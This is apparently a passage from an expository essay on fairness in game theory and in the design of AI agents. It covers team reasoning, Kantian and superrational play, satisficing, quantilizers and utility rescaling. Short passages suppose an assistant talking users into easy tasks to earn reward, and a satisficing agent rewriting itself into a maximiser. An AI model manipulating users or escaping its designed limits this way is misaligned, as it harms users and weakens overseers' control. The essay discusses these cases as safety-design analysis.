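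In Sen's best-known illustration, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. This would be a good reply if the first boy had wanted his friend to have the large apple. But if he would have taken the small one only because manners required it, he can reasonably be annoyed.

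Sen suggested that players in a prisoner's dilemma could choose as if they had different preferences. Ann prefers the 5 she would get by defecting against a cooperator to the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation, but she acts as if she ranked mutual cooperation first. If Bob does the same, both end up better off by their actual preferences. If Ann instead disliked inequality, she would also cooperate with a cooperator, but she would actually prefer the 3.

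Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under Ann's borrowed preferences, so she has to judge whether Bob will act in the same way. Sen's idea of commitment also doesn't specify which rules are worth following, or what to do when two of them conflict. For example, a rule against breaking promises and a rule of equal shares could require different divisions of the same 10 dollars.

### Team reasoning

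In Sen's examples, something competes with the agent's goals, but individual maximisers have trouble even in a simpler game called Hi-Lo, where there is no conflict.

| | Bob chooses high | Bob chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses high | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The philosopher Natalie Gold explains that standard game theory can't recommend high, even though it seems the obvious choice and both players prefer the equilibrium in which they choose it. If Ann thinks that Bob will choose high with probability *q*, she expects 2*q* from choosing high and 1 − *q* from choosing low, so high is better for her only if *q* is more than one third. Bob's choice depends in the same way on what he expects from her. If each expects the other to choose low, low is the best reply for both.

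Altruism doesn't solve the problem. If Ann and Bob each care about their total payoff, they each get 4 when both choose high and 2 when both choose low, so they still face the same choice. A maximiser with no idea what Bob will do might treat his two options as equally likely. Under the original payoffs, Ann would then expect 1 from high and ½ from low. This gives the right answer, but it treats Bob's choice as random when he is facing the same question as Ann.

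The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed a theory of how people solve such games, called team reasoning. By Bacharach's definition, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a person who team reasons works out the best feasible combination of actions for all the members of her team and then does her part. Ann asks "what should we do?" and compares all four cells of the table. Both choosing high is the best, so she chooses high. She can identify the best combination without first guessing what Bob will do, but she does need to think of the two of them as a team.

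Colman and Gold (2017) argue in *Team reasoning* that the theory also compellingly explains cooperation in social dilemmas. If the team's aim in the prisoner's dilemma is to get the largest total, a team reasoner cooperates, because mutual cooperation is worth 6, one player exploiting the other 5, and mutual defection 2.

With this aim, however, Ann would cooperate even if she knew that Bob was going to defect, because the pair would get 5 instead of 2, though she would get none of it. Sugden's account of teams could avoid this. He thinks that people are a team only as far as each of them sees herself as part of it. If Bob intends to exploit Ann, he presumably doesn't see himself as her teammate, so she has no team to reason for. But she then has to know how he sees himself, which is much the same problem that Gauthier's constrained maximisers face.

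In the ultimatum game, team reasoning towards the largest total rules out only wasting the money, since all eleven divisions add up to 10 dollars. The team needs a fairer aim than a large total, and the theory doesn't determine what that aim should be. Team reasoning is therefore most convincing where interests coincide. It is also still a form of maximising, since Ann picks whatever combination scores highest for the team instead of maximising her own utility.

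### Kantian optimisation and superrationality

The economist John Roemer also keeps people's preferences the same but changes how they choose. A Nash player chooses the action that is best for her given what the others do, while a Kantian player chooses the action she would most like everyone to take. In the prisoner's dilemma, a Kantian player compares her payoff of 3 if everyone cooperates with 1 if everyone defects, so she cooperates even if she cares only about her own payoff. The name comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow, although the connection is loose.

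*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) shows one way to formalise this. The agent scores each action by the material payoff she would receive if everybody took it, ignoring what the others actually do, and picks the action with the highest score. A Kantian described this way is maximising a utility function. She is the extreme case of Alger and Weibull's moral agent, with all the weight on what would happen if others acted in the same way. For games like this one, whether the Kantian's aim lies outside her utility function depends partly on how we describe her.

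The social theorist Jon Elster objects that Kantian optimisation looks like magical thinking, since the agent acts as if her own choice could cause others to choose the same. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, and that understanding the consequences is useful. This reply defends Kantian optimisation as a description of how people reason, but doesn't show that it is rational.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, defends cooperation without appealing to morality or magic. He compares a choice in the prisoner's dilemma to dividing 507 by 13. Two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39, although neither influences the other, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. If reasoning alone determines the rational choice, then all rational players in the same position will make the same choice. Either all cooperate or all defect, and everyone prefers that all cooperate.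 Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, assume that the others are rational, assume that the others assume this too, and so on.

In 1983 he tried this on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, C or D, which counted against all nineteen others, with the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's game but in dollars. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned 57 dollars, and if everyone had defected, 19. Fourteen defected and got 43 dollars each, while the six cooperators got 15. At least three of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, one said he would feel better about cooperating, and one didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

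Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, said that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat their choices as fixed. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem. Even someone on Hofstadter's side needs to think the players are quite similar before cooperating makes sense. Suppose Ann takes her own choice as evidence about Bob's and thinks that they will match with probability *m*. She expects 3*m* if she cooperates and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) if she defects, so she does better to cooperate only if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A superrational agent of this kind maximises her own payoff and has no separate aim of being fair. She differs from Nagel in what she thinks her choice tells her about the others.

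Small doubts can also spread. The logician Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets 100 dollars. If nobody does, everyone gets 1,000 dollars, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Kantian and superrational players refrain. An ordinary maximiser should press the button unless she thinks each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to refrain, assuming they decide independently. Hofstadter describes a player who notices her own slight hesitation and realises that the others are probably hesitating too. This makes her more hesitant, until pressing seems the only sensible choice.

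In some games, no single action works well if everyone takes it. Hofstadter imagines a billion-dollar prize that goes to one of twenty people, provided exactly one of them sends a telegram. Nobody wins if all of them send one or if none do. His solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number comes up, which gives each a chance of winning of just under 2%. Istrate proved that finding the best random rule of this kind is computationally intractable in general, even in symmetric games with two players.

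There may also be more than one best answer. In one of Istrate's games, both players get 5 if they both choose C or both choose E, but only 1 and 2 if one chooses C and the other E. A Kantian has no reason to choose C over E. The choice is harder still if Ann would most like both of them to go to the opera and Bob would most like both to go to the boxing. If we describe the actions as "go to my favourite" and "go to the other's favourite", they end up apart whichever one they both choose. Istrate suggests a shared coin toss for such cases, but players who can't communicate don't have one.

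Roemer extends his rule to the ultimatum game by supposing that chance decides who makes the offer. A player should keep only as much as she would want the other to keep in her place, which on his account leads to an equal split. But that result depends on how the players feel about risk. If both would keep *x* of 10 dollars as proposer, and a fair coin decides who proposes, each expects ½*x* + ½(10 − *x*) = 5 dollars, whatever *x* is. A player who dislikes risk prefers the equal split because it guarantees her the 5 dollars, but one who cares only about her average winnings has no reason to prefer it.

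Grillo (2026) proposes a new version of this family of rules which, unlike earlier ones, guarantees that the outcome is Pareto better than the Nash equilibrium, so that everyone benefits from cooperating.

### The duty of fair play

Kantian and superrational players cooperate because of what would happen if everyone did the same. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart instead based an obligation to cooperate on what others have already done. In 1955 he argued that when people restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. In 1964 the political philosopher John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies to schemes that benefit everyone if nearly everyone cooperates, but in which a person could take the benefits without doing her share. If the scheme is just and she has accepted its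 benefits, she owes her share even when withholding it would do no harm.

An agent with a duty of fair play checks whether there is a just scheme with rules, whether others have given something up to follow those rules, and whether it has accepted the benefits. If so, it does its part, even if it could get more by free-riding. In Hume's example of the two farmers, a village custom of helping with the harvest would oblige Ann to help Bob after he had helped her. She wouldn't need a disposition that Bob could detect in advance, and she would owe him her help even if she could get away with staying at home.

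Robert Nozick, another political philosopher, objected in 1974 with the story of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each resident is to spend one day a year playing records, reading the news and telling stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, and after 138 days your turn arrives. Nozick denies that you have to give up your day, since you never agreed to the scheme and a year of entertainment may not be worth a day of your time to you. He thinks people can't simply give you something and then demand something in return.

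Defenders of the duty can reply that receiving a benefit is not the same as accepting it. Someone who draws water from the village well has chosen to use it, but someone who hears music from the street may not have chosen to listen. This reply answers the story fairly well, but it weakens the duty in cases such as national defence, where nobody can refuse the benefit.

The duty also gives no guidance to Ann and Bob if they are strangers in a single prisoner's dilemma, because they have no scheme and neither has yet made a sacrifice that the other could repay. In the ultimatum game, the duty could require a responder to respect an established custom of equal division, but it doesn't determine which division two people should adopt if they have no custom.

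### Norms suited to an AI system's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of maximising anyone's preferences. They argue that most work on making AI safe and useful treats human values as preferences to be satisfied. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) still describes most widely deployed systems this way, but cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as its source.

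Their objection goes beyond the weaknesses of the coherence argument. Expected utility theory sets out how an agent should satisfy its preferences, but gives little guidance on which preferences are acceptable. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a program that writes copyrighted stories. A system that added up their preferences would produce the stories, whereas a norm could give copyright holders a veto.

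Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already teach norms to some extent while describing them as preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like those rated more highly. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than say what they want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard of good assistance. On this view, a good assistant also admits uncertainty about what its user wants, leaves hard choices between incomparable options to the user, and refuses to harm others on the user's behalf.

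Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out a danger in trying to put all of this into one utility function by giving the system a different reward for each role. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for completing an easy task and 4 for a hard one, and maximises its total. It then has a reason to talk its users into asking for easy tasks. To remove this incentive, they suggest that the system should rank outcomes within each context but not across contexts, which would use the incomplete preferences that Thornley defends. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale, and they don't claim it is the only way to make a system safe.

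An AI system designed this way would identify its role, rule out actions that the role's norms forbid, and use the remaining actions to serve its user's aims. A program bargaining for Ann could try to get her a good price but couldn't lie to Bob. Such norms limit how the program pursues her interests, so they might still permit many different prices. A program acting as a neutral mediator would need different norms, and someone would have to decide which role applied.

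When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its norms. They think people will agree more easily on norms than on a single ranking of all outcomes. If people can't reach an agreement, the system could follow the norms they would have agreed to. If a group's system hardly affects outsiders, the group can run it by its own standards. If a system seriously harms outsiders and the parties still disagree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this could lead to exploitation or to destructive conflict like the prisoner's dilemma. They hope that the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

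They also leave open what makes an agreement fair. It may be enough that everyone gains from a fair starting position, as in Gauthier's theory, or the terms may have to be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. They lean towards the second, more demanding standard, but neither standard includes a procedure a program could use to divide 10 dollars when the two sides disagree about what each deserves.

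## Agents that settle for good enough

A norm can stop Ann's program from lying to Bob, but the program still has to decide how much of the 10 dollars to try for. Perhaps it could satisfice, taking the first deal that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, argued in the 1950s that people often make complicated choices this way.

### Simon's aspiration level

A maximiser has to know what each option could lead to, rank all those outcomes and assign probabilities to them. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people do this in any choice of real complexity. His agent instead has an aspiration level, the lowest payoff it finds satisfactory. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level.

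One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. She would rather have 25,000 dollars than 16,000, but Simon points out that offers may arrive one by one, so that she has to answer each before she sees the next and never gets to compare the two. Settling for good enough can also greatly reduce the thinking a decision takes. In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can go in about 10²⁴ ways. In two such positions, Simon looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

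The level an agent treats as good enough rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a disappointed searcher will usually end up with something. An agent can also have several levels at once. Someone choosing a job might want a certain salary, a certain climate and a certain amount of prestige, and take the first job that offers all three. She doesn't need to know how much salary she would give up for a better climate, so she can satisfice even if her preferences are incomplete.

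An agent that stops searching when further search would cost more than it is likely to gain is an ordinary maximiser with the cost of search in its utility function. Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, describe Simon's rule this way, but Simon had something else in mind. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be 12,000, 15,000 or 18,000 dollars, and has to accept the last one. If she waits for the third day, she can expect 15,000, so on the second day she should turn down only 12,000. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000)/3 = 16,000 dollars, so a maximiser turns down 15,000 on the first day. If waiting cost her money, she would subtract that cost and make the same comparison.

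Simon worked out this kind of optimal rule in an appendix, and pointed out that the seller would need almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller who takes the first offer of 15,000 dollars or more needs no probabilities. In this example she gets 16,333 dollars on average, against the maximiser's 16,667. Simon accepted that we could ask how long people ought to search if they knew the costs of searching, but argued that they generally don't know them.

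### Win-stay, lose-shift

In a repeated game, an agent can satisfice by repeating its last action if the payoff reached its aspiration level and switching to another if it didn't. Game theorists call this "win-stay, lose-shift". The agent doesn't have to know the other player's payoffs, or even that there is another player.

Suppose Ann and Bob both follow this rule in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a fixed aspiration level of 2. They are cooperating when Ann defects by mistake.

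| Round | Ann | Bob | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |

After round 1, Ann is happy with her 5 and defects again, while Bob switches to defecting. Both then get 1, which disappoints them, so they both switch back to cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns defecting on each other after such a mistake.

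This works only if the level is above 1 and no higher than 3. With a level of 1 or less, Ann and Bob would be content with mutual defection. With a level of 4, even mutual cooperation would disappoint them, and they would keep switching between cooperating and defecting.

The rule does much worse against a player who always defects. Ann gets 0 when she cooperates and 1 when she defects. Neither is enough to satisfy her, so she alternates between the two for ever and averages 0.5 a round. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would have got by cooperating with her. With these payoffs, then, it neither gains nor loses by defecting. But if defecting on a cooperator paid 5.50, the defector would average 3.25 and do better than a player who cooperated with her.

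Ann isn't reliably kind to others either. If she defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, she gets a payoff of 5, is content, and keeps defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift involves no concern for the other player, though it can look like forgiveness when two agents who use it meet.

### Levels that move with experience

Ann's trouble with the defector comes from insisting on 2 when she can't get it. Suppose her level moves a little towards each payoff she receives:

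new level = *λ* × old level + (1 − *λ*) × latest payoff

Lambda is between 0 and 1, and a higher lambda makes the level change more slowly. If lambda is 0.9 and Ann starts with a level of 2, her level drops to 1.8 after she cooperates with the defector and gets 0, then to 1.72 after she defects and gets 1. After eleven rounds, her level is 0.94 and she has cooperated six times. In the twelfth round she defects and gets 1, which is now good enough, so she defects from then on. With a lambda of 0.99, she would take roughly 110 rounds to settle on defecting.

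*Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) presents satisficing as adapting to experience instead of maximising a utility function. The best-known result about satisficing comes from *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998), which models the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the model, a player whose payoff falls below their aspiration level switches actions with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall, and occasionally a random "tremble" shifts a player's aspiration level. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspiration levels change slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

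Trembles can help players escape mutual defection, as a simplified case in which disappointed players always switch shows. Suppose lambda is 0.9 and Ann and Bob are stuck defecting, with both levels at 1. A tremble raises Ann's level to 1.20. A payoff of 1 now disappoints her, so she cooperates and gets 0, while Bob gets 5, which raises his level to 1.40. Ann goes back to defecting and both get 1, which is now below both their levels, so both switch to cooperating. Mutual cooperation is harder to upset for good, because players who are used to getting 3 won't settle for 1.

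Without trembles, the outcome depends heavily on where the levels start. Two agents who begin by defecting with levels of 0.5 are satisfied at once and never try anything else. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) shows that, under a related learning rule, play can settle on Pareto optimal outcomes but also on certain Nash equilibria, depending on the players' initial aspirations. High initial levels also help in easier games, such as Hi-Lo, where a single outcome is best for everyone. *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* (Pazgal, 1998) shows that, under certain assumptions about trembles, satisficers whose levels start high enough almost always end up at that outcome. So, without having to think of themselves as a team, they can solve a problem that stumps individual maximisers.

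*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) simulates a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, which works like the public good game described earlier. Each agent divides some units of a resource between itself and the group. If its reward falls short of its target, it picks its next contribution at random. Stimpson and Goodrich scaled the rewards so that each agent earns 1 if all of them give everything and 0 if all of them give nothing.

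Two agents usually reached full or nearly full cooperation. Their levels started between 1.5 and 2, higher than any reward available in that game, and changed slowly, with a lambda of 0.95 or 0.99. Starting high makes agents reject every outcome at first, and as their levels fall, full cooperation is usually the first one that satisfies both. Results were somewhat worse when agents had more possible contributions to choose from, and much worse in bigger groups. With ten agents and a moderate number of choices, the average reward fell to about 0.5. Agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, did even worse in this kind of game and mostly ended up giving nothing.

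The result for two agents may be less certain than it sounds. Chu and van Vliet (2011) report in the slides *Multi-agent learning Satisficing strategies* that Stimpson and co-workers ran the ordinary prisoner's dilemma 5,000 times under favourable conditions, and every run ended in cooperation. Of Chu and van Vliet's own 5,000 runs, 94.1% did.

Stimpson and Goodrich proved that a satisficer is likely to learn to give nothing to opponents who give nothing, provided that its aspiration level doesn't start too low and changes slowly. With four possible contributions, their formula gives a probability of at least 56% when lambda is 0.9 and over 99.99% when it is 0.99, where a higher lambda means slower change. Otherwise the agent may settle for giving a little to opponents who never give anything back. However, an agent that changes its level more slowly also takes longer to settle.

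A cleverer opponent can exploit the agent's moving aspiration level, a trick that Crandall and Goodrich (2008) call "pumping" in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*. The opponent treats the agent badly until the level sinks, then treats it well so that the level rises. The agent becomes dissatisfied with its safest action and starts experimenting again, which exposes it to more bad treatment. In one game where the agent could have guaranteed itself 2 a round, a fairly simple learning program worked out how to keep the agent below that when lambda was 0.99, but not at 0.999.

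Something similar can happen to Ann in the prisoner's dilemma. Bob cooperates once while she is cooperating, defects twice, and then repeats the pattern. She gets 3, then 0, then 1, and her level stays above 1, so she never settles on defecting. She averages 1.33 a round and Bob averages 3. Crandall and Goodrich designed an improved version of the agent, which learns when to raise its own level, and proved that its long-run average will almost certainly be close to or above what its safest action guarantees. But in this game defecting guarantees only 1, and Ann already averages more than that.

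### Bargaining with an aspiration level

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game will accept 2 dollars or more out of 10, and the proposer knows it. A proposer who cares only about money will offer exactly 2 and keep 8, and the responder will be satisfied. A known aspiration level therefore works just like the commitments discussed earlier, and a designer who wants more money has an incentive to build an agent with a higher aspiration level.

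If both designers do this, there may be no deal. A proposer who wants at least 7 dollars and a responder who wants at least 4 both get nothing, because their levels add up to 11 dollars and there are only 10 to split. When the levels add up to less than 10, there are often several deals that satisfy both sides, and satisficing doesn't determine which one they should choose.

The players can still reach a deal if their levels adjust and they get to try again. If getting nothing lowers each level by a tenth, the levels go from 7 and 4 to 6.30 and 3.60, and then to 5.67 and 3.24. On the third attempt, the proposer is willing to offer 4 dollars and the responder is willing to accept. If only the responder's level falls, it reaches 2.92 by the fourth attempt, and she accepts 3 dollars from a proposer who still wants 7. The more stubborn player does better, whether or not their original demand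 was fair.

A responder who insists on half and a satisficer with a level of 5 dollars behave identically when there are 10 dollars to divide. If there are 20, the satisficer still accepts 5, while the fair responder refuses anything under 10. If there are 6, the fair responder accepts 3 and the satisficer turns it down. Years of low offers can also lower a satisficer's level to what it has been getting. A fair responder may get used to low offers too, but she can still think they are unfair.

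### Avoiding failure for oneself and the group

Simon's satisficer considers only its own payoff. The engineer Wynn Stirling developed another kind of satisficing, in which agents try to avoid failure both for themselves and for their group. Archibald and colleagues argue that this suits groups better than maximising does. If each member insists on its own best outcome, the group may find the result unacceptable. There can be many acceptable outcomes, so members who only want to avoid failure have some room to compromise.

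In Stirling's theory, an agent gives each option two scores. Selectability measures how well the option achieves the agent's goal, and rejectability measures how much of the agent's resources it uses. Each kind of score adds up to 1 across all the options. An option is good enough if its selectability is at least *q* times its rejectability, and the agent can lower *q* to consider more options. A car buyer might keep a modest car with a selectability of 0.13 and a rejectability of 0.07, and rule out a better one with scores of 0.27 and 0.33 because it isn't worth the money.

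In a group, these scores can depend on what the other members prefer. Combining the members' scores gives the group its own scores for each combination of actions. A compromise is a combination that is good enough for the group and for every member. If there isn't one, the members can lower *q* and look again. In a simulated search by agents that had to stay in radio contact, some stopped exploring and stayed put to relay messages for the rest, although the designers hadn't explicitly programmed them to.

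Archibald and colleagues apply the theory to an ultimatum game in which the proposer can make only a high or a low offer. The proposer has a degree of greed *g* and the responder a degree of indignation *d*, both between 0 and 1. When *q* is 1, their formulas imply that the proposer makes the low offer if *g* is more than 1/(2 − *d*), and the responder refuses if *g* × *d* is more than ½.

| Greed | Indignation | Offer | Response |
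|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Low | Accepts |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | High | Accepts |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Low | Refuses |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | High | Refuses |

The first three rows make sense. A greedy proposer takes advantage of an easygoing responder, a more moderate one takes care not to offend, and a very greedy one offends a touchy responder and gets nothing. In the last row, the responder refuses a high offer, even though the paper's assumptions imply that she always wants to accept one. She refuses because her scores are averages over the offers the proposer might have been inclined to make, and she would accept if she reacted to the actual offer. Archibald and colleagues instead attribute the refusal to unreasonable indignation.

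It is also debatable how far this theory departs from maximising. Stirling's test comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi's work on which hypotheses to keep when the evidence is inconclusive. Levi derived it by maximising expected utility over sets of hypotheses rather than single ones. An agent that uses the test keeps the best set of options instead of picking the best single option.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

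Satisficing appeals to some AI researchers because an agent with modest aims seems less likely to do something extreme. Stuart Armstrong disputed this in a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose an agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a certain level, and can rewrite its own program. It could turn itself into a maximiser with the same utility function. If that works, it should lead to at least as much expected utility as anything else the agent could do, so this plan is good enough whenever any plan is, and the agent has no reason to reject it.

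Suppose Ann's program will accept any plan with which she can expect at least 4 dollars out of 10. It could propose an even split, or it could hand over the negotiation to another program that finds out the least Bob would accept and offers him exactly that. Both plans meet this standard. Handing over might take less computation, and if Bob is a tough negotiator, it might be the only plan that does meet the standard.

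This argument differs from the earlier one about pressure towards coherence, because nobody is pumping the satisficer for money and it loses nothing by staying as it is. The title of Armstrong's post overstates the argument, which shows only that a satisficer has no reason against becoming a maximiser. Ann's program, for example, stops at the even split if it considers that first. The argument also doesn't apply to Simon's satisficers, which settle for good enough because they can't do the calculations that maximising requires. It applies to an agent that could maximise but has a goal that doesn't require it. This is a serious problem for the agent's designer, because whether the agent stays modest could depend only on the order in which it considers its plans.

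Capping the utility function doesn't solve the problem. An agent that gets no extra utility from having more than 5 dollars is still a maximiser, and it will prefer a 99.99% chance of getting 5 dollars to a 99.9% chance. It might go to great lengths to gain that extra fraction of a per cent.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limited agent, which she called a quantilizer. The designer starts with a list of ordinary actions and how often each occurs, for example among people in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how common they are. (This *q* is unrelated to Stirling's.) If *q* is 1, the agent behaves just like the people it was modelled on, and as *q* gets smaller, it behaves more like a maximiser.

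Suppose there are 1,000 equally common actions, and the one that ranks highest by the agent's utility function would be a disaster. An agent that picks an action at random has a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster, while a maximiser is certain to cause it. A quantilizer with *q* at 10% picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked actions, so its chance is 1%.

The general result follows from the same reasoning. Picking from the top fraction *q* can make any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful or how to measure the harm. This also partly answers Armstrong, because if people in the agent's position hardly ever build a maximiser, a quantilizer will hardly ever build one either.

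How fair a quantilizer is depends on the behaviour it starts from. Suppose that out of 100 ordinary proposers, 50 offer 5 dollars, 30 offer 4, 15 offer 3 and 5 offer 1, and that the responder will accept any offer. The quantilizer's goal is to keep as much as it can.

| Agent | Average offer | Average shortfall from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposers | 4.20 dollars | 0.80 dollars |
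| Quantilizer, *q* = 50% | 3.40 dollars | 1.60 dollars |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 10% | 2 dollars | 3 dollars |
| Maximiser limited to the same offers | 1 dollar | 4 dollars |

With *q* at 50%, the shortfall is exactly twice that of ordinary proposers, the most the bound allows. With *q* at 10%, the bound is 8 dollars, a larger shortfall than any of these offers could produce, so here it guarantees nothing.

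The guarantee also weakens as an agent makes more choices. If each of ten choices in a row is a separate draw from the top half, some sequences become 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as before. The same happens when several agents act at once. If some harm occurs only when two agents both do something rare, and each is a quantilizer with *q* at 10%, the harm can become 100 times as likely, although each agent stays within its own limit. The bound also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it, which often isn't true in dealings with others. Bob may respond differently to a low offer if he knows it came from a program built to favour low offers.

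## Whether the views of fairness predict different behaviour

An agent might play fair because it has a taste for fairness, because fairness benefits it, or because fair play is an aim separate from its preferences. One objection is that these explanations differ only in wording, since some utility function describes whatever a fair agent does, and the agent is therefore a maximiser in every case.

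### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has given a simple way to construct such a function. It assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do next, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else, so the agent always maximises its utility. Grace's example is a creature that twitches on the ground, whose function assigns 1 to each twitch when it happens. If Ann refuses any offer under 4 dollars, her function assigns 1 to refusing after an offer of 3 and 1 to accepting after an offer of 4, and has no term for money or fairness.

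Shah argued that the coherence argument alone can't establish that advanced AI will pursue goals. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour with no goal, then we can't learn whether an AI has goals from the fact that it is a maximiser. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reader calls this reasoning technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the pursuit of goals.

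The recipe works for fair agents too, but to write the function down, we must already know what Ann does in every situation. Suppose we have only seen her refuse 3 dollars on Monday. One function predicts that she will refuse 3 dollars again on Tuesday and another predicts that she will accept, and both fit what she did on Monday.

An ordinary utility function is useful because it is shorter than a list of the choices it describes. There are eleven ways to divide 10 dollars in whole dollars, and so 55 pairs of divisions that Ann could choose between. Giving each division a number determines all 55 choices, so we can use her first few choices to predict others, and we might be wrong. Shah's function has a separate entry for every choice, so no choice Ann makes could contradict it.

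Grace also objects that a function can fit an agent's behaviour without describing what goes on inside it. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while in the other car one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. Similarly, two programs may both offer half, one because it dislikes inequality and the other because it expects Bob to refuse anything less, and we need to change the situation to tell them apart.

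### Dividing a sum in secret

Suppose Ann has 10 dollars and can pass any part of it to Bob. He can't refuse, and he will never learn that there was anything to divide. If fair play is only a policy for getting better treatment, she keeps everything, since nobody can treat her better or worse for it.

The two preference models predict different behaviour here. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, Ann gives half if her beta, the weight on her dislike of being ahead, is above 0.5. In Rabin's model, she keeps everything because Bob has done nothing kind that she could repay. If fairness is a separate aim, a rule of equal shares requires her to give 5 dollars, but the duty of fair play requires nothing because Bob hasn't done his part in any joint scheme.

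The dictator game comes close to this test, and many people give something in it, which seems to show that some people's fairness is more than a selfish policy. But the results vary widely. Fehr and Schmidt (2005), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, a survey of such research, compare testing theories in this game to testing the law of gravity with a table tennis ball. In one experiment they describe, the experimenter tripled every gift and all the participants gave something. In another, the participants had earned the money in a quiz, and roughly 90% gave nothing.

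The participants may also feel watched. *Fairness overrides reputation* (Güney and Newell, 2013) cites a study in which people divided money more generously when a pair of eyes appeared on the computer screen. Someone who learned to be fair because others were watching might also keep the habit when no one was, so gifts in the laboratory don't rule out the policy view.

The preference view also has difficulty explaining what people do when the price of generosity changes. When the other person receives 2 or 3 dollars for each dollar given up, some people give so much that they end up with less than the recipient, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula rules out. In one study of this kind with 141 participants, 44% were completely selfish, 35% tended to equalise payoffs and 21% maximised the total. An agent with "a preference for fairness" might therefore prefer equal payoffs or the largest total.

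### Rescaling one side's utilities

Ann and Bob have twelve apples to divide, and each wants as many as possible. If we assign each of them one unit of utility per apple, a rule of equal utility gives them six apples each. Suppose we assign Bob two units per apple instead. He makes the same choices as before, but the rule now gives him four apples and Ann eight, so that each has eight units. He has lost two apples because we changed the scale of his utilities. Under a rule that maximises total utility, the same change would have given him all twelve.

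Bob may object that he gets more out of each apple because he is hungrier. His choices can show how much he wants apples compared with other things, but not compared with how much Ann wants them. For that comparison, we need other evidence, such as when each of them last ate, and a view about why that evidence matters.

One way to put Ann's and Bob's utilities on a common scale is to set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Each apple is then worth 1/12 to each of them, and they get six each. But an option that nobody will choose can change the fair split. Suppose Bob alone might also have received a crate of 24 apples. If we count the crate as his best outcome, an apple is worth only 1/24 to him, and equal utility requires giving him eight apples and Ann four.

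Gauthier's rule of equal relative concessions is also unaffected by the units of utility, but it depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose Bob's utility is the square root of his number of apples, so that he is indifferent between three apples for certain and a coin toss for all twelve. Ann's utility is still proportional to her number of apples. If they can cut up apples, the rule gives Bob about 4.6 and Ann 7.4, since each then gives up 38% of the utility they would get from all twelve. Bob gets fewer apples because he dislikes gambling, which doesn't seem like a good reason.

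The economist John Harsanyi multiplied each person's utilities by a weight and added up the results. If we double Bob's utilities, we can halve his weight and get the same total. But someone has to choose the weights, and people's own choices don't determine them.

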